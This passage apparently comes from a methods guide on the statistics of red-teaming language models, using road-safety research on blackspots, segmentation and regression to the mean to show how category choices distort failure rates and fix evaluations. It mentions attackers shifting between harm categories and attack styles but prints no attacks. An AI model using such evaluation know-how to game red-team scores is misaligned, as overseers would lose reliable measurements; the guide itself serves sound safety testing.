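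*Accident Migration*, a reply to Boyle and Wright, pointed out that the effect also seemed to occur after treatments that drivers could not see. This counts against risk compensation, since drivers are unlikely to respond to an improvement they do not notice. But Fawaz and Mountain (1992) described continuing disagreement about whether migration was real or an illusion caused by selection, and BITRE's evaluation called the issue "controversial and unsettled". The speed-camera study found that some drivers avoided the roads with cameras, which may have shifted accidents to other roads more directly.

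A red team can tell the possible explanations apart more easily than road researchers could. It can run both models on fresh inputs in the unfixed categories and check how many real requests each category receives.

| Explanation | Old model on fresh inputs | New model on the same inputs | Real requests in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression upwards | Worse than in the first test | About the same as the old model | No change |
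| Side effect of the fix | About as expected after shrinkage | Worse than the old model | No change |
| Attackers moving | About as expected after shrinkage | About the same as the old model | More harmful requests |

More than one of these can happen at once. A difference between the models could also come from the retraining itself rather than the fix examples, and training a copy without those examples would help to detect this.

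Attackers who switch categories cannot affect the score on a fixed test, because the team decides how many inputs each category gets, but they can reduce the benefit of a fix. Suppose a model receives 1,000 fraud requests a day and a fix cuts its failure rate on them from 20% to 10%. If nobody changes behaviour, the fix prevents 100 failures a day. If 400 of the requests move to a category with a 15% failure rate, they cause 60 failures and the remaining 600 fraud requests cause another 60, so the fix prevents only 80.

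### What a report of a fix should state

A report of a fix should answer the questions in the earlier checklist for auditing an improvement. It should also include:

- how the team chose the categories, how many it chose from, and whether their definitions stayed the same;
- the number of independent inputs and failures before and after, in every category, including the unfixed ones;
- the number of attempts per input, the model settings, and the judge's error rates for each version;
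- whether the developers had seen the retest inputs or close variants of them;
- the estimated effect with an interval and, for an empirical Bayes estimate, the fitted distribution and the results under other plausible ones;
- any change in the model's willingness to answer harmless requests.

For the empirical Bayes example, a summary could read: "Of eight categories, we fixed the three with the most failures. Their combined failure rate fell from 19% to 11%. After correcting for selection, we estimate a relative reduction of 35%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 66%. The interval does not include uncertainty about the fitted distribution, and we did not rerun the old model."

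## Choosing category boundaries and checking how much they matter

The methods for estimating, ranking and evaluating categories all start from a list that somebody drew up. Dividing the same test results differently can change which category looks worst, how much of its score seems due to luck, and how well a fix appears to work.

### One test with three different worst categories

Suppose a red team tests three topics (A, B and C) with three attack styles (X, Y and Z) and tries 20 independent inputs for each combination. The table shows the failures.

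| | Style X | Style Y | Style Z | Whole topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Topic B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Topic C | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Whole style | 8 of 60 (13%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 34 of 180 (19%) |

The worst category is B when results are grouped by topic, Z when they are grouped by style, and A-Z, with a failure rate of 40%, when they are grouped by combination of topic and style. The choice of grouping would therefore change what a team tries to fix. A team that grouped its results by topic would work on B, even though style Z caused fewer failures there than in any other topic.

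Subtracting the variance expected by chance from the observed variance, as in the empirical Bayes procedure, gives an estimate of how much of each difference is real.

| Categories | Observed variance | Chance variance | Weight on own data | Worst category, observed | Worst category, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.02 | B, 23% | 19% |
| Styles | 0.0093 | 0.0026 | 0.72 | Z, 30% | 27% |
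| Combinations | 0.0149 | 0.0077 | 0.48 | A-Z, 40% | 29% |

The topics' failure rates vary almost exactly as much as they would by chance alone, so the estimate for B shrinks to the overall average. The styles seem to really differ, so the estimate for Z keeps most of its distance from the average. A-Z has the highest estimate, but it keeps about half of its distance because it has only 20 inputs.

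Three categories are too few to estimate a spread reliably. If the observed rates were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from 0 to 0.98 for topics and from 0 to 0.99 for styles. The results suggest style matters more than topic, but they do not prove the topics are alike.

Grouping by topic and grouping by style are also only two of the 280 ways to divide the nine combinations into three categories of 60 inputs. The worst category's failure rate ranges from 20% to 32% depending on the grouping, even though the 34 failures are the same.

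### Small categories and large ones

Small categories have noisier scores, but large ones can hide failures that are concentrated in a small share of their inputs. Suppose a category has 200 inputs, and 20 of them use a trick that works 60% of the time while the other 180 succeed 5% of the time. The category should show about 21 failures, a rate of 10.5%, which would not stand out on a list where the average is 10%.

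Splitting that category into ten groups of 20 would reveal the trick if one of the groups matched it. But if a team splits 1,000 inputs into fifty groups of 20, and every group has a true failure rate of 10%, the worst group's observed failure rate will be about 27% on average. A group at 60% would therefore stand out, but a group at 25% would not. Small categories are useful for finding severe, local faults, but much less useful for ranking categories with fairly similar failure rates.

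### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers face the same difficulty, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem, because they often work with averages for districts whose borders were drawn for another purpose. In 1934, C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl noticed that the correlation between juvenile delinquency and house rents tended to rise when they merged census areas into fewer, larger ones. In the 1970s, the geographer Stan Openshaw merged Iowa's 99 counties into larger zones in thousands of ways. The correlation between the Republican vote and the share of older residents was 0.35 across the counties, but it changed substantially with the choice of zones.

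*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. Results can change with the size of the units (scale) and with the position of the borders between units of the same size (zoning). In the paper's example, the correlation between population density and the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote across a state's congressional districts ranges from almost perfectly negative in Idaho to almost perfectly positive in Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is weak evidence about voters, because the state has only two districts and a correlation between two points is always perfectly positive or perfectly negative. Red-teaming results from very few categories can be just as misleading.

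Lee and colleagues tested how often changing borders changes a conclusion. They simulated data on a 100-by-100 grid, merged the squares into larger units in various ways, and ran the same regression on each resulting map. Nearly a third of all pairs of maps gave inconsistent results in one setting, and more than a tenth did even in the best setting. In the main set of checks, all the disagreements were about whether an effect was statistically significant, and none were about the direction of a significant effect.

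Many researchers check their results on one alternative map, which is weak evidence when many maps are plausible. If a conclusion holds under only two-thirds of them, a single check will still support it two times in three, while five independent checks will all support it only 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend first giving a reason for the choice of units, then testing the few alternatives that the reason does not rule out. They also warn that smaller units are not automatically better. If a cause operates on whole towns, analysing streets as if they were independent makes a false result more likely.

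A red team can follow the same advice by asking where a fix would act. If the available fix is a filter that recognises an attack style, the team needs failure rates by style. If different people write the training examples for fraud and for self-harm, it needs rates by topic. If a release policy sets a limit for each harm, the team has to report by harm regardless of what other categories it uses. Categories of prompts don't have to form one connected area, as a geographer's districts normally do, so a red team has more freedom in drawing boundaries and more ways to draw them badly.

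### Boundaries that follow the failures

Drawing category boundaries after looking at the failures gives the worst results. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Tahir, Washington and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of segmentation approaches on the before-after evaluation of engineering treatments*. They took crash data from 440 km of rural two-lane highway in Queensland, Australia, and invented a treatment that did nothing, so a correct analysis would find no change in crashes. They assigned the treatment to road segments at random in ten data sets and to blackspots in five, then estimated its effect with the empirical Bayes method.

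The experiment compared four ways of cutting the highway into segments. One followed the *Highway Safety Manual*, which starts a new segment where the road's features change. Another used fixed lengths between kilometre posts. The other two used grouping algorithms, Fisher's method and K-means, to set the boundaries according to the crash data.

| How the segments were cut | Error when treated sites were random | Error when treated sites were blackspots |
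|---|---|---|
| Road features (*Highway Safety Manual*) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Fixed length | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Crash data, Fisher's method | 6.1% | 28.8% |
| Crash data, K-means | 8.6% | 35.4% |

Dividing the road into sections based on its crashes caused limited error when the treated sites were random, as did choosing blackspots when the section boundaries were unrelated to crashes. Doing both produced errors of 29% and 35%, even with the standard correction for regression to the mean. If the errors were in the usual direction, a worthless treatment would have appeared to prevent about a third of crashes. The experiment covers one highway and only five blackspot data sets, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other roads, but the gap between the two kinds of boundary is large.

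The reason is that such an analysis selects on failure twice. The algorithm first draws a segment around a run of crashes, some of which fell close together by chance, and the analyst then picks the segments with the most crashes.

The same thing can happen with test inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have a true failure rate of 10%. If the team divides them into twenty categories of 50 without looking at the results, the worst category's observed failure rate will average 18.5%, as calculated earlier. If the team tries ten unrelated ways of dividing them and reports the worst category from any of the ten, that average rises to about 23%. A program that could put any input in any category could collect the roughly 100 failures into two categories, each with a failure rate of 100%.

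Empirical Bayes cannot correct this, because it estimates the spread of true rates from the categories it is given. In the extreme case, with two categories at 100% and eighteen at 0%, it would attribute almost all the variance to real differences and give each category's own data a weight of 0.98. On a retest with new inputs, the "worst" categories would score 10%.

### Segment length and moving windows

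Road agencies still have to decide how long a segment should be. Segments that are uniform in every respect can be very short. In *A Pilot Application of the Sliding Window Screening Method on Virginia Roadways*, Cho and Lan (2023) found that 81 of the 300 interstate segments in the state's road database for the Fredericksburg area were 0.001 miles long, or about five feet. A single crash on a segment that short gives it a very high crash rate.

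Cafiso, D'Agostino and Persaud (2018), in *Investigating the influence of segmentation in estimating safety performance functions*, compared four ways of dividing an Italian motorway that had 831 severe crashes in eight years. Prediction equations fitted worst when every recorded feature had to be constant within a segment. This rule produced 544 segments, some only 12 metres long. The equations fitted best when segments were all 650 metres long or each contained two curves and two straights. One measure of fit tends to grow with the number of segments, and it ranked the main equations in exactly that order, so it is hard to compare across the four methods. Earlier work they review found that segments could be too long as well as too short, and that quieter roads need longer ones. By the same logic, a red team should use broader categories where failures are rare.

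A sliding window avoids choosing one set of boundaries. Cho and Lan merged neighbouring pieces of road with the same traffic and road type, which reduced about 5,000 segments to 674. They then moved a 0.3-mile window along each segment in steps of 0.1 miles and calculated how far the number of crashes in each position exceeded the predicted number. Each segment received the score of its worst window.

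The size of the window affected some rankings. One stretch of interstate with ten crashes within a tenth of a mile fell from 5th to 17th among interstate segments when the window grew from 0.3 to 0.7 miles. Another, whose crashes were spread evenly, rose from 17th to 6th. But the choice of year mattered more. One segment ranked 661st in 2016 and first in 2020.

Rankings of very short units were even less stable. When Cho and Lan ranked 10,655 separate units of up to 0.1 miles, one on Interstate 95 came 4th in 2016 and 10,583rd in 2019. But using short units also revealed what seems to be a real hotspot, a unit on State Route 3 that ranked first three years in a row while the units beside it usually ranked far below. Distinguishing these two cases required more than one year of results.

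Scoring a segment by its worst window adds a bias. By this measure, 54% of the Virginia segments had more crashes than predicted in an average year, and Cho and Lan suggest that the share may exceed half because crashes are unevenly spread within segments. Long segments should also tend to rank higher by chance because they contain more windows, although the study found little correlation between length and rank. A red team would create the same bias by scoring each topic by its worst subtopic, since a topic with twenty subtopics is more likely than a topic with five to have one that scores badly by chance.

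Cho and Lan advise against relying on one year's ranking and propose investigating any segment that reached the top ten in any of the five years. That rule produced a manageable list of 21 segments, but each segment had five chances to make the list by luck. Pooling the five years before ranking would make better use of the data.

More accurate records can make smaller units more useful. Iqbal (2019), in *Midblock Crash Analysis Using Short Segments and Precisely Geocoded Crashes*, found that South Carolina road segments at least 0.1 miles long often hid a single dangerous spot, such as one driveway. Segments of 50 or 100 feet became practical only because the police had started to record crash locations more precisely. Narrow red-team categories likewise depend on accurate labels. If a program sorts prompts into fifty subtopics and mislabels a fifth of the prompts, failures that belong to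 one subtopic will be recorded under several.

Another method, peak searching, starts with short windows and lengthens them until the estimate is precise enough, which commonly means a standard error of no more than half the estimate. This rule does not protect against lucky and unlucky scores, because a high observed rate makes it easier to pass, whether or not luck made the rate high. In the 180-input example, A-Z and A-X both have 20 inputs, but A-Z passes with a standard error of 11 points on a rate of 40%, while A-X fails with a standard error of 7 points on a rate of 10%.

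The measure used to compare these methods can favour one of them. Azam, Bhargava and Armstrong tested both on about 95 miles of highway in *Establishing a Scientific Approach for Identifying Hotspots in Montana*. The sliding window's hotspots contained 803 crashes and peak searching's contained 628, and they preferred the sliding window for its better coverage. But its hotspots were also longer in total, and a longer stretch of road normally has more crashes. Peak searching generally found more crashes per mile.

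Crashes per mile can also mislead. Shabani, Ayoubinejad and Baradaran Rahmanian (2024), in *Identification of Road Black Spots Based on the Sliding Window Optimization*, used a clustering algorithm to choose window lengths for a 194 km highway in Iran, and required every blackspot to begin and end at a crash. They report that the resulting 122 candidates had a higher crash density than those from fixed windows. That result was almost certain, because the method trims the empty road at both ends. A stretch that begins and ends at a crash and has four crashes contains only three gaps, so even if crashes were scattered at random, the combined density of many such stretches would be about a third too high. Crash density therefore can't count as evidence for these boundaries, since the crashes determined them, though Shabani and colleagues also report better results on other tests.

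### Fixed lists and discovered categories in AI tests

Most red teams take their categories from an existing list of harms instead of drawing boundaries around failures. A list written before the test cannot be fitted to its results, and it allows comparisons between tests. But these lists usually group inputs by type of harm, and a model's weaknesses may depend instead on the attack style, the language or the length of the conversation. In the 180-input example, a list of harms would show three topics that are hard to tell apart and would miss style Z.

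A team can avoid this problem with little extra work by labelling each input with several features when writing it. The team can then group the same results by any of those features.

Other teams use a program to find weak categories, which machine-learning researchers call slice discovery. A slice is a subset of inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors. Some methods group inputs by content alone, and others also use the model's errors to form the groups. Only the second kind repeats the mistake of dividing a road into sections based on where crashes happened, but both kinds search many groups for the worst.

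Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a method that groups by content. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each test question requires.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar embeddings, then divides each group again, until it has built a tree.
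4. A language model writes a description of each group, working upwards from the smallest.

The program then searches the tree from the top down for groups in which the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a user-set threshold. It reports a group only if accuracy in all its sufficiently large subgroups is also significantly below it. For example, if the model is bad at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic within it, the program searches the subgroups of algebra for the weak ones. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini answered 75% of questions about combinations and arrangements correctly, but 49% of those about geometry with trigonometry.

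Building the tree does not use the model's results, so the category boundaries do not depend on where the model failed. The results do determine which groups the program reports, and the program tests every group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If 200 groups all had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, up to ten on average would look significantly weak by chance. The smallest group the program can report has five questions. With a threshold of 50%, such a group counts as weak if the model gets all five wrong, which a model with a true accuracy of 50% would do about 3% of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct the tests and leave users to allow for this when setting the threshold.

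Zeng and colleagues checked the weak groups on new data. They split each benchmark at random, for example into 4,000 mathematics problems for building the tree and 1,000 for testing. To place a new problem in the tree, the program compares its embedding with the centres of the clusters at each level, without using the model's result. Accuracy on the new problems in the weak groups was generally below the threshold, so the weaknesses were mostly real. Further training on examples aimed at those weaknesses also raised accuracy on the whole test set 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics examples did. Regression to the mean cannot explain that result, because the test set was sampled at random rather than selected for failures. However, these were tests of ability, and they did not try the method on red-team data.

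TextDiff, one of the methods they compared it with, is closer to drawing boundaries around failures. A language model reads samples of questions that the tested model got right and wrong, and proposes descriptions of what the wrong ones have in common. TextDiff then scores each description on the same set of results and keeps those where the tested model did worst. Some of the patterns will be accidents of that sample, and scoring them on the same sample will make them look real.

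A team that groups only the failures also cannot calculate a failure rate for each group, because it has not counted the similar inputs that the model handled well. If half of all failures involve role-play, this suggests a weakness in role-play only if clearly less than half of all inputs involved it.

A discovered category can also expose a fault in the scoring. When Zeng and colleagues built a tree from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the responses of two models, they found a group of requests on which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. In a red-team test, a cluster of apparent failures could likewise be judge errors, so someone should read the responses before the team starts on a fix.

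### A procedure for checking the boundaries

1. Before seeing any results, write down the main categories, the reason for choosing them, and the few other divisions that would also be reasonable.
2. Label each input with all the features that these divisions need.
3. Estimate the failure rates at several levels at once, such as styles and the combinations within them.
4. If a program or a person searches for weak categories, use one half of the data for the search and the other half to score what it finds.
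5. Test whether the worst category found is worse than the same search would find by chance.
6. Repeat the main conclusions under the other divisions from step 1, and report which of them survive.

In the 180-input example, step 3 needs only a small extension of the shrinkage calculation. It first shrinks each style's rate towards the overall average, then shrinks each combination's rate towards the typical rate for its style. It can leave out topics because their estimated variance is close to zero. The typical rate for style Z comes to 26%, and each combination keeps 27% of its distance from that rate.

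| Combination | Observed | Estimated from combinations alone | Estimated from styles and combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Z | 40% | 29% | 30% |
| C-Z | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| B-Z | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| B-X and B-Y | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| A-X and A-Y | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| C-X and C-Y | 5% | 12% | 13% |

Including the styles barely changes the estimate for A-Z, but it puts the estimate for B-Z above those for B-X and B-Y, even though B-Z had fewer failures. This is an improvement only if style Z is as effective on topic B as on the other topics, and 20 inputs per combination are too few to tell. A larger data set would justify a full hierarchical model, which can also include topics and the uncertainty about each spread.

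The split in step 4 works only if the search produces a rule that can sort new inputs without knowing whether they failed, such as a written description or the centre of a cluster. The team then applies the rule to the other half and counts the failures and passes.

Step 5 uses a permutation test. The team shuffles the passes and failures among the inputs, repeats the whole search and records the worst category. After several thousand shuffles, the team knows how bad the worst category tends to be when every input is equally likely to fail. If the data contain several responses to one prompt, the team should shuffle them as a block. Statisticians call this a scan test when the search covers overlapping windows or neighbourhoods. Epidemiologists use scan tests to look for clusters of disease.

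In the 180-input example, about 15% of shuffles give at least one of the nine combinations eight or more failures, so A-Z alone is weak evidence of a special problem. Only about 2% give one of the three styles 18 or more failures. If the team had planned to compare only styles, this would be fairly strong evidence that styles differ. But if it looked at topics, styles and combinations before noticing Z, the fair comparison is with the most surprising of all 15 categories in each shuffle, allowing for their different sizes. About 7% of shuffles produce a category at least as surprising as Z.

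The team can then report how each conclusion held up.

| Conclusion | Result under other divisions |
|---|---|
| The model fails on about 19% of these inputs | Holds, because every division uses the same inputs with the same weights |
| B is the worst topic | Does not hold, because topics differ no more than chance would explain |
| Z is the worst style | Holds for topics A and C but not for B, and is less certain after allowing for the search |
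| A-Z is the worst combination | Comes first by both methods of estimation, but could easily be due to chance |

Given these results, the team would do better to try new inputs in all three style Z combinations, and in B-X and B-Y, than to start by repairing topic B. It can then decide whether to fix the style or one combination.

The boundaries must also stay the same after a fix. If the team moved the A-Z inputs out of topic A and into a new category, the failure rate for topic A would fall from 20% to 10% without any change in the model. If a team revises its categories, it should re-sort the old results by the new definitions before comparing failure rates.
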